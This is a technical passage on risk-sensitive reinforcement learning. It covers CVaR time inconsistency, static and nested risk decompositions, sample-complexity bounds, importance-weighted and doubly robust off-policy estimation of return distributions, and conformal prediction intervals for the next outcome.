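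Suppose that the decision-maker uses CVaR at 70%. At the start, a plan to gamble gives −50 with probability 20%, 10 with probability 50% and 100 with probability 30%. The worst 70% of outcomes are all the −50s and 10s, with a mean of −7.1. A plan to take the certain 0 has a mean of 2.9 over its worst 70%, so it is better. Now suppose that the first situation arises. The worst 70% of the gamble's outcomes are now all the −50s (40%) and some of the 100s (30%), with a mean of 14.3. The certain option is still worth 0, so the decision-maker who planned to refuse the gamble now prefers it.

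This happens because the same 70% covers different outcomes at the two times. At the start, the 10s from the second situation take up most of the tail, and none of the 100s fall in it. Once the second situation is no longer possible, the tail includes 100s, which make the gamble look good.

A controller that recomputes its best plan at every step may start with a plan whose CVaR is 2.9 and then take the gamble, for which the CVaR at the start is −7.1. An analyst estimating the worst case should therefore evaluate the actions the controller will actually take, including any that depart from its earlier plans.

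Nested CVaR avoids the inconsistency because it values each later state by the rule that will apply there. In this problem it recommends the gamble both before and after the situation is known. Yet a consistent measure can still be too optimistic. At the start, nested CVaR values this plan at 11.2, while the mean over the worst 70% of outcomes is −7.1.

### Two ways to compute static CVaR

For a fixed policy, static CVaR follows from the distribution of returns. Finding the policy with the best static CVaR is harder, because the best action may depend on the history as well as the current state. Two families of methods record the relevant part of that history as an extra number in the state.

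The mathematicians Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a method in 2011 that tracks the return so far. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, set it out in a general form. It starts from the formula of Rockafellar and Uryasev, which finds CVaR by searching over cutoffs. For a given cutoff, the method gives the policy a budget $b$ equal to that cutoff and subtracts each reward as it arrives. Whatever remains of the budget at the end, if positive, is the shortfall below the cutoff. Minimising an average shortfall is an ordinary problem about means, so the usual Bellman equation solves it once the state includes the budget:

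$$V(s,b) = \max_a E\big[V(S',\,b-r)\big], \qquad V_{\text{end}}(b) = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\max(b,0).$$

The last step is to choose the starting budget $b_0$ that makes $b_0 + V(s_0,b_0)$ as large as possible.

On the route at 25%, the best starting budget is 20, the same as the best cutoff, and the result is again −67.4. The budget also shows why the best action depends on the return so far. A vehicle whose return exactly equals the cutoff should avoid any gamble that could lose, while one too far below the cutoff to catch up should maximise its mean return.

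The drawback is that the budget can take any value in a range, so a computer has to round it to a grid. Wang and colleagues show that a grid with spacing $\varsigma$ adds an error of at most $(1 + 1/\alpha)\,\varsigma$ for CVaR. With a spacing of 0.1, this bound is 0.5 when $\alpha$ is 25% and 10.1 when $\alpha$ is 1%.

Chow and colleagues proposed the other approach in 2015. They track the current risk level, using a formula that splits CVaR across the possible next states. If there is no reward before the next state,

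$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G \mid s) = \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha\xi(s')}(G \mid s').$$

The factors $\xi(s')$ are the opponent's reweighting from the dual form of CVaR, under the same limits as before. Moving to state $s'$ changes the level from $\alpha$ to $\alpha\,\xi(s')$. On the route, a starting level of 25% falls to 24.2% after the first place and to 9.2% by the twentieth. The opponent can multiply the danger by one over the current level, so its crash chance rises along the route as the level falls. Nested CVaR gives a different figure because it resets the level to 25% at every place.

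A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so it is easier to put on a grid than a budget is. Researchers also hoped that a single calculation would give the best policy for every starting risk level. Many papers adopted the method, and Hau and colleagues list an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

### Why the risk-level method can understate danger

The splitting formula is correct for a policy that does not depend on the risk level. It fails when an algorithm chooses the best action separately for each level and then treats the resulting value as achievable. Hau and colleagues proved this using the two-situation problem at a risk level of 50%.

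The best achievable CVaR there is 0. If the decision-maker takes the certain option, the worst half of outcomes are all zeros. If they take the gamble, the worst half of outcomes averages −14. But the risk-level recursion returns 4, however fine the grid is.

The recursion gives 4 because it lets the decision-maker choose after seeing how the opponent divides the tail. The opponent assigns a share $\zeta$ of the tail to the first situation, which makes $\zeta$ the risk level there. If the decision-maker had committed to the certain option, the opponent would set $\zeta = 1$ and the value would be 0. But the gamble has a positive CVaR at levels above 60%, so a decision-maker who saw $\zeta = 1$ would take the gamble, which has a mean of 40. The opponent therefore chooses $\zeta = 0.6$, where both options are worth 0, and the total is $0.6\times 0 + 0.4\times 10 = 4$. In reality there is no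 opponent to observe, so the policy has to fix its action in advance, and no action gives 4.

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) worked out when this error arises. They prove that the value from the risk-level recursion is at least as high as the policy's true CVaR. Since higher returns are better, any error makes the policy look safer than it is. The two values agree when the algorithm can assign risk levels to the points of each trajectory that meet three conditions. The levels must multiply to give the worst-case reweighting of complete trajectories. At each step, the reweighted probabilities must add up to one. At each level, the policy must choose the action that the trajectory contains.

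Their version of the counterexample has a third action. In it, the algorithm produces a policy that takes the certain option at levels up to 50% and gambles at higher levels. The policy starts at 50% and takes the certain option. But the true worst half of its outcomes lies entirely in the first situation, so the level there would have to be 100%, and at that level the policy would have gambled. No assignment of levels satisfies all three conditions, so the recursion's value is too high.

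In the same example, Godbout and Durand also find that no single policy is best for all starting levels. The best policies for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the first situation at a level of 50%, but each needs a different action there. They recommend training a separate policy for each level of interest, as the budget method already requires.

An analyst can still use the splitting formula to evaluate a written treatment protocol or any other policy whose actions depend only on the state. If a risk-level algorithm produced the policy, the safe course is to ignore the value the algorithm reported, fix the actions, and recompute CVaR from the distribution of returns.

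Hau and colleagues prove that a similar method does work for VaR, even when choosing a policy. VaR splits into a maximum over ways of dividing up the tail, and an algorithm can swap the order of that maximum and its search for the best action without changing the answer, but CVaR splits into a minimum, so swapping can change the answer. They also show that a published formula for splitting entropic value at risk, which is related to the entropic risk measure, overstates the value even for a fixed policy, and they give a correct formula.

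### How much data the choice of measure requires

Once the analyst has to learn the environment from data, the choice of measure affects how much data is enough. Several results from 2025 and 2026 give bounds on the amount needed to find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, with rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. Many of them cover a whole family of measures, the optimised certainty equivalents:

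$$\mathrm{OCE}_u(G) = \sup_b \big\{\, b + E[u(G-b)] \,\big\}.$$

Here $u$ is a utility function that gives diminishing weight to gains and extra weight to losses. Setting $u(t) = -\max(-t,0)/\alpha$ gives CVaR, and $u(t) = (1-e^{-\beta t})/\beta$ gives the entropic measure.

The results also differ in the data access they assume. Some require a simulator that lets the researcher start from any state and try any action as often as they like, which is impossible with a hospital archive. Bounds for fixed records include a factor for data support. To compute it, divide how often the best policy visits each state-action pair by how often the behaviour policy did, and take the largest ratio.

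For nested CVaR with a simulator, Deng and colleagues prove that a number of samples proportional to $H^4/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ is enough, where $H$ is the effective horizon. For ordinary means, the number grows as $H^3$. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the number of samples by 16 instead of 8, and lowering the level $\alpha$ from 25% to 1% multiplies it by 625. They also prove that every method needs at least about $H^4/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ samples in the hardest cases, so the fourth power of $H$ cannot be improved for any fixed level below $\gamma$. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* adds a lower bound of $H^2/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, which confirms that the square of $1/\alpha$ is unavoidable. At an effective horizon of 100, however, this bound is larger than the earlier one only for levels under about 0.01%.

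These requirements grow without limit as the tail shrinks to the point where only the worst possible trajectory counts. For that case, Deng and colleagues find the best policy with a number of samples proportional to $1/p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition. The other paper proves that no finite number is enough if $p_{\min}$ can be arbitrarily small, which is consistent with the first result. The guarantee from Deng and colleagues therefore helps only an analyst who knows a positive lower limit on $p_{\min}$.

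Wang and colleagues prove that the number of trajectories needed to estimate static CVaR from fixed records grows at most as $H^4/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$, times the number of states and the factor for data support. The dependence on $\alpha$ may be too pessimistic. Deng and colleagues cite a lower bound for static CVaR that grows only as $1/\alpha$, from earlier work on learners that explore by acting. Wang and colleagues also give a general lower bound, but it is zero for CVaR at a level such as 25%, so it doesn't show whether the $1/\alpha^2$ dependence is necessary.

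Wang and colleagues state an upper bound of the same order for nested risk, but a simple case contradicts it. A vehicle meets twenty forks in a row. At each fork, it reaches safety with probability 75% and continues onwards with probability 25%. If it continues onwards all twenty times, it must choose between a safe action and a fatal one. Nested CVaR at 25% counts only the onward branch at every fork, so its value depends entirely on that last decision. About one trip in a trillion gets that far. If the recorded drivers chose each action half the time, the factor for data support is only 2, yet the analyst would need about a trillion trips to see the decision once. Each further fork multiplies that number by four, so it eventually exceeds any bound that grows as a fixed power of the horizon. For learners that explore by acting, Deng and colleagues list a lower bound from 2022 with the same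 exponential growth. A simulator avoids the problem by starting at the last decision.

Bahrami and colleagues also assume fixed records, but their bounds for nested entropic risk allow for rarely visited states. Their upper bound is inversely proportional to how often the best policy visits its rarest state. Their lower bound does not contain this factor, so whether it is necessary for the entropic measure is an open question. Both bounds contain the term $(e^{\beta H} + e^{-\beta H} - 2)/\beta^2$, which causes the exponential growth mentioned earlier. When $\beta H$ is 1, the lower bound is only about 9% above its value for ordinary means.

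| Source | Risk measure | Data | Enough | Unavoidable in the hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Nested CVaR | Simulator | $H^4/\alpha^2$ | $H^4/\alpha$, for a fixed level below $\gamma$ |
| *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* | Nested CVaR | Simulator | $H^6/\alpha^2$ | $H^2/\alpha^2$ |
| Wang and colleagues | Static CVaR | Recorded trajectories | $H^4/\alpha^2$ | No useful bound at ordinary levels |
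| Bahrami and colleagues | Nested entropic | Recorded single steps | $H^2(e^{\beta H}+e^{-\beta H}-2)/\beta^2$, divided by the frequency of the rarest state | $H(e^{\beta H}+e^{-\beta H}-2)/\beta^2$ |

All entries also scale with $1/\varepsilon^2$ and the number of states. The simulator bounds grow with the number of actions, and the bounds for recorded data grow with the data-support factor.

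## Bounding bad outcomes by reweighting recorded trajectories

An analyst who has records of one policy can estimate the bad outcomes of another by counting some recorded trajectories more heavily than others. This approach needs no model of the environment, and it can give lower bounds on VaR and CVaR that hold with a stated probability. It works best for short sequences, because each extra decision can at least double the data required.

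### The weighted distribution of returns

When the analyst divides a trajectory's probability under the target policy $\pi$ by its probability under the behaviour policy $\mu$, the environment's factors cancel:

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

This ratio is the importance weight of the trajectory. Computing it takes only the probabilities with which the two policies choose the recorded actions.

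The oldest use of these weights is to multiply each recorded return by its weight and take the average, which estimates the mean return of the target policy. It does not help with the tail. A return of 20 with a weight of 5 becomes 100, which no trip can earn, so the quantiles of the multiplied returns are meaningless. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, apply the weights to the count of trajectories instead. The probability that the target policy's return is $z$ or less is a sum over trajectories, which the analyst can rewrite in terms of the behaviour policy:

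$$F_\pi(z) = \sum_{\tau} p_\pi(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{G(\tau)\le z\} = \sum_{\tau} p_\mu(\tau)\,w(\tau)\,\mathbb{1}\{G(\tau)\le z\}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last sum is an average over trajectories of the kind on record, so the natural estimate from $n$ recorded trajectories is

$$\hat F(z) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\mathbb{1}\{G_i \le z\}.$$

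Chandak and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased at every $z$, and that its largest error over all $z$ shrinks to zero as the number of records grows. Both results require the behaviour policy to give at least some minimum probability to every action the target policy might take.

For example, suppose the recorded drivers chose at the start of each trip whether to drive slowly, and chose to drive slowly 20% of the time. The target policy always drives slowly. Each slow trip has a weight of $1/0.2 = 5$, and every other trip has a weight of 0. If 200 of 1,000 recorded trips were slow and 20 of those ended in a crash, the estimated chance of a crash under the target policy is $5\times 20/1000 = 10\%$.

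The estimated VaR is the lowest recorded return at which $\hat F$ reaches $\alpha$. In this example it is −100 at 10% and 20 at 25%. Writing $q$ for this estimate, the estimated CVaR is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = q - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\max(q - G_i,\,0),$$

which is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with weighted records. At 25% it gives $20 - 4\times 0.10\times 120 = -28$. Chandak and colleagues also give a simpler formula, which adds up the weighted returns at or below $q$ and divides by $\alpha$, but it is valid only for continuous distributions. Here it would give 32, which is more than the best possible trip.

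The weights average 1 in the long run but may not in a given dataset. If 210 of the drivers had happened to go slowly, $\hat F$ would have reached 1.05, which is impossible for a probability. The analyst can cap the estimate at 1, or divide by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Either correction introduces a bias that disappears as the data grow.

The method does not require the environment to have the Markov property. The records may even omit information that influenced both the actions and the outcomes, as long as they include the probability with which the behaviour policy chose each action. An automated recommendation system can log these probabilities, but a doctor cannot, so an analyst using medical records has to estimate them, and the bounds are then no longer guaranteed. If the doctors also relied on information that nobody recorded, the estimate may stay wrong however many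 records there are.

### A confidence band for the whole distribution

The 10% crash chance in the example is only an estimate, and a cautious analyst wants a limit on how much higher the true chance could be. The standard confidence band around an estimated distribution is designed for ordinary samples, in which every record counts equally. Chandak and colleagues instead start from high-confidence off-policy evaluation, a method that Philip Thomas and colleagues published in 2015. It bounds the mean of an importance-weighted quantity from a finite sample, even if a few of the weights are very large. For any fixed $z$, the quantity $w\,\mathbb{1}\{G\le z\}$ has mean $F_\pi(z)$, so an interval for its mean is an interval for one point of the distribution.

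To see how such intervals produce a band, suppose that crashes on the route vary in severity and a return can be anything from −100 to 20.

1. The analyst picks a few returns as key points, here −50 and 0.
2. At each key point, the analyst computes an interval for the probability of a return that low or lower. Suppose the intervals are 5% to 12% at −50, and 15% to 30% at 0. If each has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that either is wrong is at most 5%.
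3. The analyst fills in the rest using the fact that this probability can never fall as $z$ rises. Between −50 and 0 it must be at least 5% and at most 30%. Below −50 it is at most 12%, and above 0 it is at least 15%.
4. The analyst finds the worst distribution inside the band by following its upper edge, which puts as much probability as possible on low returns. This distribution has 12% of trips at −100, 18% at −50 and 70% at 0.

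The worst distribution has a mean of −21, a VaR at 25% of −50 and a CVaR at 25% of −74. These figures are lower bounds on the target policy's mean, VaR and CVaR. All three bounds hold together with 95% confidence, because they can fail only if the true distribution lies outside the band.

The bound on CVaR depends heavily on the lowest return the analyst considers possible. If a crash could have a return of −1,000 instead of −100, the 12% would move to that value and the bound on CVaR would fall from −74 to −506, even though the records had not changed.

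Adding key points narrows the gaps between them but widens each interval, because each interval must then have a smaller chance of error. Chandak and colleagues use about $\log n$ key points, choose their positions with 5% of the data, and compute the intervals from the other 95%. An analyst who cares only about CVaR can choose positions that tighten the bounds on the lower tail and loosen them elsewhere.

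They tested the method on a diabetes simulator, a simulated recommendation system and a grid world where the agent sees only part of its state. The bounds on CVaR needed more data to tighten than those on the median, because CVaR depends on the tail. The bounds on the mean were about as tight as those from the 2015 method, which was designed for means. A bootstrap version, which recomputes the estimate on many resampled copies of the data, gave much tighter bounds, but their coverage is only approximate. The behaviour policies in these tests followed the target policy with probability at least one half and otherwise acted at random, so the ratio for a single decision could not exceed 2. The paper also extends the band to environments that change over time.

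### The curse of horizon

A ratio of 2 has little effect in one decision, but the weight is the product of the ratios from all of them. Suppose the recorded drivers tossed a coin to choose between two manoeuvres at each of the 20 places, and the target policy always takes the first. Each match doubles the weight, and any mismatch makes it zero. A completed trip that matches at all 20 places has a weight of $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576. Fewer than one recorded trip in a million matches at every place, so 10,000 recordings have about a 1% chance of containing one. Researchers call this problem the curse of horizon.

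Crashes are easier to match because they end the trip early. If the first manoeuvre has a 1% chance of a crash at each place, 10,000 recordings will contain about 100 matching crashes, half of them at the first place. Crashes after the seventh place account for more than 60% of the true risk, but about half of all such datasets contain no matching crash that late. The true chance of a crash under the target policy is 18.2%, but the estimate is below 10% more than half the time and above 100% about 1% of the time. The estimate is unbiased only in the sense that these errors would average out over many datasets, and the analyst has just one.

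Dividing by the sum of the weights doesn't solve the problem. In nearly every dataset, the only trips with any weight are crashes, so the estimated chance of a crash becomes 100%.

Huang and colleagues worked out how quickly the error of weighted estimates shrinks in general. With $n$ recorded trajectories, the largest error in the capped estimate of the distribution is at most about

$$c_1\sqrt{\frac{E_\mu[w^2]}{n}} + c_2\,\frac{w_{\max}}{n},$$

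where $w_{\max}$ is the largest possible weight and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. They also prove that once $n$ is large enough, no estimator can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times the first term. The same holds for CVaR. If $D$ is the range of possible returns and $\alpha$ the size of the tail, the upper and lower bounds on its error are both proportional to

$$\frac{D}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{E_\mu[w^2]}{n}}.$$

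Their theorems define the level $\alpha$ as one minus the size of the tail, so the factor appears there as $D/(1-\alpha)$. Halving the tail therefore quadruples the data needed for the same accuracy.

With drivers who choose by coin toss, $E_\mu[w^2]$ doubles at each place and reaches about a million after twenty places. Reducing the square root to 0.01 would then take about ten billion recorded trips, compared with 10,000 if the target policy itself had produced the records.

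The lower bound applies to methods that must work in every environment, including those where the whole history affects what happens next. Huang and colleagues prove it by treating each complete trajectory as a separate option whose outcome gives no information about the others, but the route has more structure. If the danger at a place depends only on the place and the manoeuvre, and the two manoeuvres are equally dangerous, the same 10,000 trips contain between about 4,100 and 5,000 uses of the first manoeuvre at every place. The analyst can then estimate the danger at each place separately and multiply the chances of surviving each one. This crash estimate has a standard error of only about half a percentage point.

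That accuracy depends entirely on the assumption. Suppose the first manoeuvre heats the brakes, and they fail if a driver uses it fifteen times in a row. Nearly all the recorded drivers switched between manoeuvres, which gave their brakes time to cool. An estimate pieced together from their trips would miss the danger, and the analyst would find almost no sign of it in the records.

### Combining weights with a model

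Piecing trips together in this way is a simple case of estimating with a model. The analyst fits a model of the environment to the records and computes the target policy's distribution of returns in that model. The estimate has no large weights, but all errors in the model carry over to it. Huang and colleagues developed a doubly robust estimate, which starts from the model's prediction and uses importance weights only to correct it. "Doubly robust" traditionally means that an estimate converges to the truth if either the model or the weights are right.

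Let $\bar F(z\mid s)$ be the model's estimate of the probability that the return from state $s$ onwards is $z$ or less, and $\bar F(z\mid s,a)$ the same after action $a$. For each recorded trajectory, the analyst works backwards from the last step:

$$\hat F_t(z) = \bar F(z\mid s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}\left[\hat F_{t+1}\!\left(\frac{z-r_t}{\gamma}\right) - \bar F(z\mid s_t,a_t)\right].$$

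The first term is the model's prediction for the current state. The brackets contain the difference between what followed in the record and what the model predicted for the recorded action. The final estimate averages $\hat F_0$ over all trajectories. The corrections cancel the model's error on average, so the estimate remains unbiased even when the model is wrong. A good model reduces the variance, because the action ratios then multiply small differences instead of whole probabilities.

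In a small sample, the doubly robust estimate may not be a valid distribution function, because the subtraction can make it decrease as $z$ rises or fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Huang and colleagues fix this by forcing the estimate to be nondecreasing and clipping it to that range. The doubly robust estimate can still be worse than plain weighting if the model is bad enough.

A perfect model doesn't remove the curse of horizon either. It removes the variance from the behaviour policy's choice of actions, but the variance from randomness in the environment is still multiplied by the squared weights. Huang and colleagues prove that, in environments where the rewards so far reveal the path taken, no unbiased estimate can have a lower variance than the doubly robust estimate with a perfect model. With 10,000 coin-tossing drivers and a perfect model of the route, the doubly robust estimate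 of the crash chance still has a standard error of about 130 percentage points. The analyst would do better to use the model alone, but couldn't know that it was perfect.

Huang and colleagues compared the methods in two simulated environments, each with a horizon of 200 decisions. In Cliffwalk, an agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid with a cliff along the bottom edge. The reward is −1 for each step and −100 for stepping off the cliff, and in every cell the agent has a 5% chance of slipping towards the cliff. In the diabetes simulator, the policy chooses insulin doses, and the reward for each step is 1 when the patient's blood glucose is in the healthy range, −1 when it is too high and −2 when it is too low. The behaviour policies mixed the target policy with random actions. The researchers fitted the model to one half of the data and used the other half to estimate returns, then swapped the halves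 and averaged the results.

In both environments, the doubly robust estimates had smaller errors than the purely weighted ones, both for the whole distribution and for CVaR. With very few trajectories, the model alone could be more accurate than any other method. But this advantage may not extend to worst cases, since in Cliffwalk the model estimated the low-cost end of the distribution well but the high-cost end, where the falls are, poorly.

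The Cliffwalk results also show that an analyst interested in bad outcomes should add up the weights of the bad trajectories. This gave far more accurate estimates of CVaR than adding up the weights of the good trajectories and subtracting the total from 1, which brings the noise in those weights into the estimate. Huang and colleagues also propose using, at each return, whichever of the two estimates has the smaller sample variance. In their tests, this did at least as well as the better of the two, but it can fail badly when data are scarce. On the coin-toss route, for example, the dataset will almost certainly contain no matching completed trips. The estimate based on completed trips then has a sample variance of zero, so the rule selects it and puts the chance of a crash at 100%.

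### Methods without trajectory weights

Other methods learn the distribution of returns one step at a time, and so never multiply ratios over a whole trajectory. A recent example comes from Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression*. They train a neural network $f(s,a,u)$ that takes a state, an action and a level $u$ between 0 and 1, and returns the $u$-quantile of the return. For each recorded step, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, the algorithm draws an action $a'$ from the target policy and a random level $u$, and computes

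$$y = r + \gamma f(s',a',u).$$

Because $u$ is random, $y$ is a random sample from the network's current estimate of the return. The algorithm then refits the network to all these samples and repeats. The network takes the quantile level as an input, so it can represent every quantile, whereas the fixed lists of quantiles missed every crash on the route.

Kuang and colleagues measure the error as the average gap between the true and estimated quantiles over all levels. CVaR is the average of the quantiles up to $\alpha$, so its error is at most this gap divided by $\alpha$, which again makes small tails harder to estimate. They prove that the gap shrinks at the same rate as the error of comparable methods that estimate only the mean. Their bound grows as the effective horizon to the power 1.5, much more slowly than exponential growth.

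The gap can still shrink slowly. With $N$ recorded steps, it shrinks as $N^{-k/(2k+d)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $k$ measures how smooth the quantile function is. With ten inputs and $k=2$, this is $N^{-1/7}$, so halving the gap takes 128 times as much data.

The guarantee depends on three main assumptions. First, the data must cover the states and actions that the target policy reaches. Second, the distribution of returns must be smooth enough, which rules out the original route because it has only two possible returns. Third, the network must satisfy Bellman completeness, which means that one step of the recursion turns any distribution the network can represent into another it can represent, or at least approximate well.

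The researchers tested how data support affects the method's error in CartPole, a simulation of a cart balancing a pole. They collected four datasets in which the target policy chose 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% of the actions and the rest were random. More data reduced the error in all four cases, and the error was larger when the target policy had chosen fewer of the actions. With data from the target policy alone, the network reproduced the distribution of returns well. The method gives an estimate but no confidence bound, so it does not provide a guaranteed worst case.

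### Limits that apply to every method

The exponential growth can return under weaker assumptions, even for methods that never compute a weight. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, studied a setting that seems favourable. The analyst describes each state and action with $d$ numbers, called features, such as the vehicle's speed and its distance from the next bend. For every policy, the expected future return is exactly a weighted sum of these features, a condition known as realisability. The recorded features also vary as evenly as possible in every direction.

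For a single decision, ordinary linear regression would then give an accurate estimate from a modest amount of data. For $H$ decisions, they prove that for any method there is an environment where estimating the mean return, even roughly, takes at least on the order of

$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

recorded steps. With four features and twenty decisions, this is $2^{20}$, the same million as on the coin-toss route. The environments in the proof have only two actions and a number of states proportional to $dH$, so the difficulty doesn't come from an enormous state space.

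This happens because errors grow as the method works backwards. Each step's estimate relies on the estimate for the next step, and data that cover every direction of the features can still omit the states the target policy visits. Regression then has to extrapolate, which magnifies the error. According to Che, the error grows at each step by a factor of about $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of features, so it roughly doubles with four features. The result concerns the mean return, but estimating the whole distribution accurately is at least as hard, because an analyst could calculate the mean from it.

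In 2021, Andrea Zanette proved exponential lower bounds on the amount of data needed to evaluate a policy or find a good one in discounted problems without a fixed horizon. The bounds hold when values are linear in known features, even if the analyst sees the exact rewards and transition probabilities at the recorded states and actions, and even if the data come from the best distribution that could be chosen in advance. A learner that can interact with the environment needs far less data because it can use what it has already seen to choose what to sample next.

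Also in 2021, Dylan Foster and colleagues proved the first section's result that isolated steps can be too little to learn from even when the data include everything any policy might reach. In the hardest cases, as Che describes it, the number of steps needed grows at least as the cube root of the number of states, even if no policy visits any state-action pair more than 16 times as often as it appears in the data. This growth can be as prohibitive as exponential growth in the horizon, though it is not itself exponential in the horizon. A state with 100 yes-or-no readings has $2^{100}$ possible values, and the cube root of that is about ten billion. The difficulty comes from recorded states that no policy could reach, such as a cleaning robot being on a shelf because someone put it there. The learner cannot tell that these states are irrelevant, and they distort its estimates.

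Wang, Foster and Kakade point to two stronger assumptions, either of which makes evaluating a policy manageable again: the data's distribution is close to what the target policy would produce, or the model class meets a condition such as Bellman completeness. A larger network is not automatically safer, because adding features can break completeness, although it never breaks realisability. For completeness, the model must also be able to represent the result of applying a step of the recursion to each new function.

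Che lists the combinations of assumptions under which researchers have settled whether finding a good policy is feasible. A problem is feasible here if the amount of data needed grows only as a fixed power of the horizon and the other quantities involved, and not with the number of states.

| What the model class can represent | What the data support | Form of the records | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
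| The value of every policy | Every direction of the features | Isolated steps | No |
| The value of every policy | Everything any policy reaches | Isolated steps | No |
| The value of every policy | Everything any policy reaches | Whole trajectories | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | Everything any policy reaches | Isolated steps | Yes |
| Bellman completeness, with rewards linear in the features and free of chance | What one policy reaches | Isolated steps | Yes, for doing about as well as that policy |
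| The value of one policy only | What one policy reaches | Whole trajectories | No |

A problem that is feasible in this sense can still require an impractical amount of data. For the workable combination that uses whole trajectories, the best known guarantee requires a number of trajectories proportional to $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, where $C$ is the data-support factor and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in the mean return. With 20 decisions ($H = 20$), $H^7$ alone is about 1.3 billion.

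## Prediction intervals for the next outcome

A patient about to start a treatment plan wants to know how their own case could turn out, which an average over all patients does not tell them. A confidence interval gives a range for a fixed property of the policy, such as its mean return or its CVaR, and narrows towards a single number as records accumulate. A prediction interval gives a range for one future return, and more records cannot remove the part of its width that comes from chance. On the route, enough recorded trips would narrow the confidence interval for the mean to values very close to −1.9, but each trip returns either 20 or −100.

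Methods designed for averages do badly at predicting single outcomes. Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*, adapted importance-sampling and doubly robust intervals to this task. In their simulations, these intervals contained the outcome much less than the intended 90% of the time, because they don't account for how much outcomes vary around the mean. Conformal prediction instead sets the interval using a model's errors on records that were not used to train it.

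### Split conformal prediction

The most common version is split conformal prediction. Suppose the analyst wants a lower bound on the next return that fails with probability at most $\alpha$.

1. The analyst divides the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set of $n$ trajectories.
2. The analyst fits a model to the training set. It predicts a return $\hat G(s)$ from the starting state $s$.
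3. For each calibration trajectory, the analyst computes a score $v_i = \hat G(s_i) - G_i$, which is how far the return fell below the prediction.
4. The analyst adds one more score, equal to infinity, to stand for the next trajectory, whose return nobody knows yet. The number $q$ is the $(1-\alpha)$-quantile of all $n+1$ scores.
5. For a new starting state $s$, the lower bound is $\hat G(s) - q$.

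The guarantee requires the calibration trajectories and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same when their order changes. Independent runs of one policy in one unchanging environment meet this condition. The next score is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$, so it exceeds $q$ with probability at most $\alpha$. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the bound is then lower than necessary. Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) note in *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* that coverage is also at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$ if no two scores are equal.

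The infinite score makes up a share $1/(n+1)$ of the total. If that share is larger than $\alpha$, the quantile is infinite and the bound is minus infinity. A finite bound therefore needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration trajectories: 19 for 95% coverage, 99 for 99% and 999 for 99.9%. A better model would not reduce this number, because the next outcome is the worst of all $n+1$ with probability $1/(n+1)$, and without further assumptions the records set no limit on how bad it could be.

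### Coverage on average and coverage for the data in hand

Every trip on the route starts in the same state, so the analyst can skip the model and use the earlier bound. That bound is the lowest of the five recorded returns and has a guaranteed coverage of 83%.

About 37% of all five-trip datasets from this road contain no crash. The bound is then 20, and it holds if the next trip also goes well, which has a probability of 82%. The other 63% of datasets contain at least one crash, so the bound is −100 and always holds. The average over all datasets is

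$$0.37\times 0.82 + 0.63\times 1 = 93\%.$$

This is above the guaranteed 83% because many returns are tied. But an analyst with five crash-free trips is in the first group, where the bound holds only 82% of the time. The gap is wider on the road with a 3% chance of a crash at each place. Average coverage there is 98% because nearly every dataset contains a crash, but after five crash-free trips the bound holds only 54% of the time.

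The 93% figure is marginal coverage, which *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes as an average over both the calibration data and the next case. Conditional coverage holds one of these fixed. The 82% figure is conditional on the dataset, so it averages only over the next case.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, proves how much coverage can vary between datasets when the records are independent. Coverage given the dataset is at least as favourable as a random draw from the distribution

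$$\mathrm{Beta}\big((1-\alpha)(n+1),\ \alpha(n+1)\big),$$

which has mean $1-\alpha$ and variance $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. For the lowest of five returns, this means that the chance of coverage being $x$ or less is at most $x^5$. At $x = 82\%$ the limit is 37%, exactly the share of crash-free datasets on the route. Setting $x^5$ to 5% gives $x = 55\%$, so the analyst can be 95% confident that the bound will hold for at least 55% of future trips. The earlier upper bound of 45.1% on the chance of a crash expresses the same limit.

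*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 calibration records for most purposes. With that many, the actual coverage of a 90% interval has a standard deviation of about one percentage point across calibration sets. Bounding rare disasters takes more records. If the lowest of 999 returns is used as a lower bound, the next return falls below it 0.1% of the time on average, but in up to 5% of datasets this happens at least 0.3% of the time.

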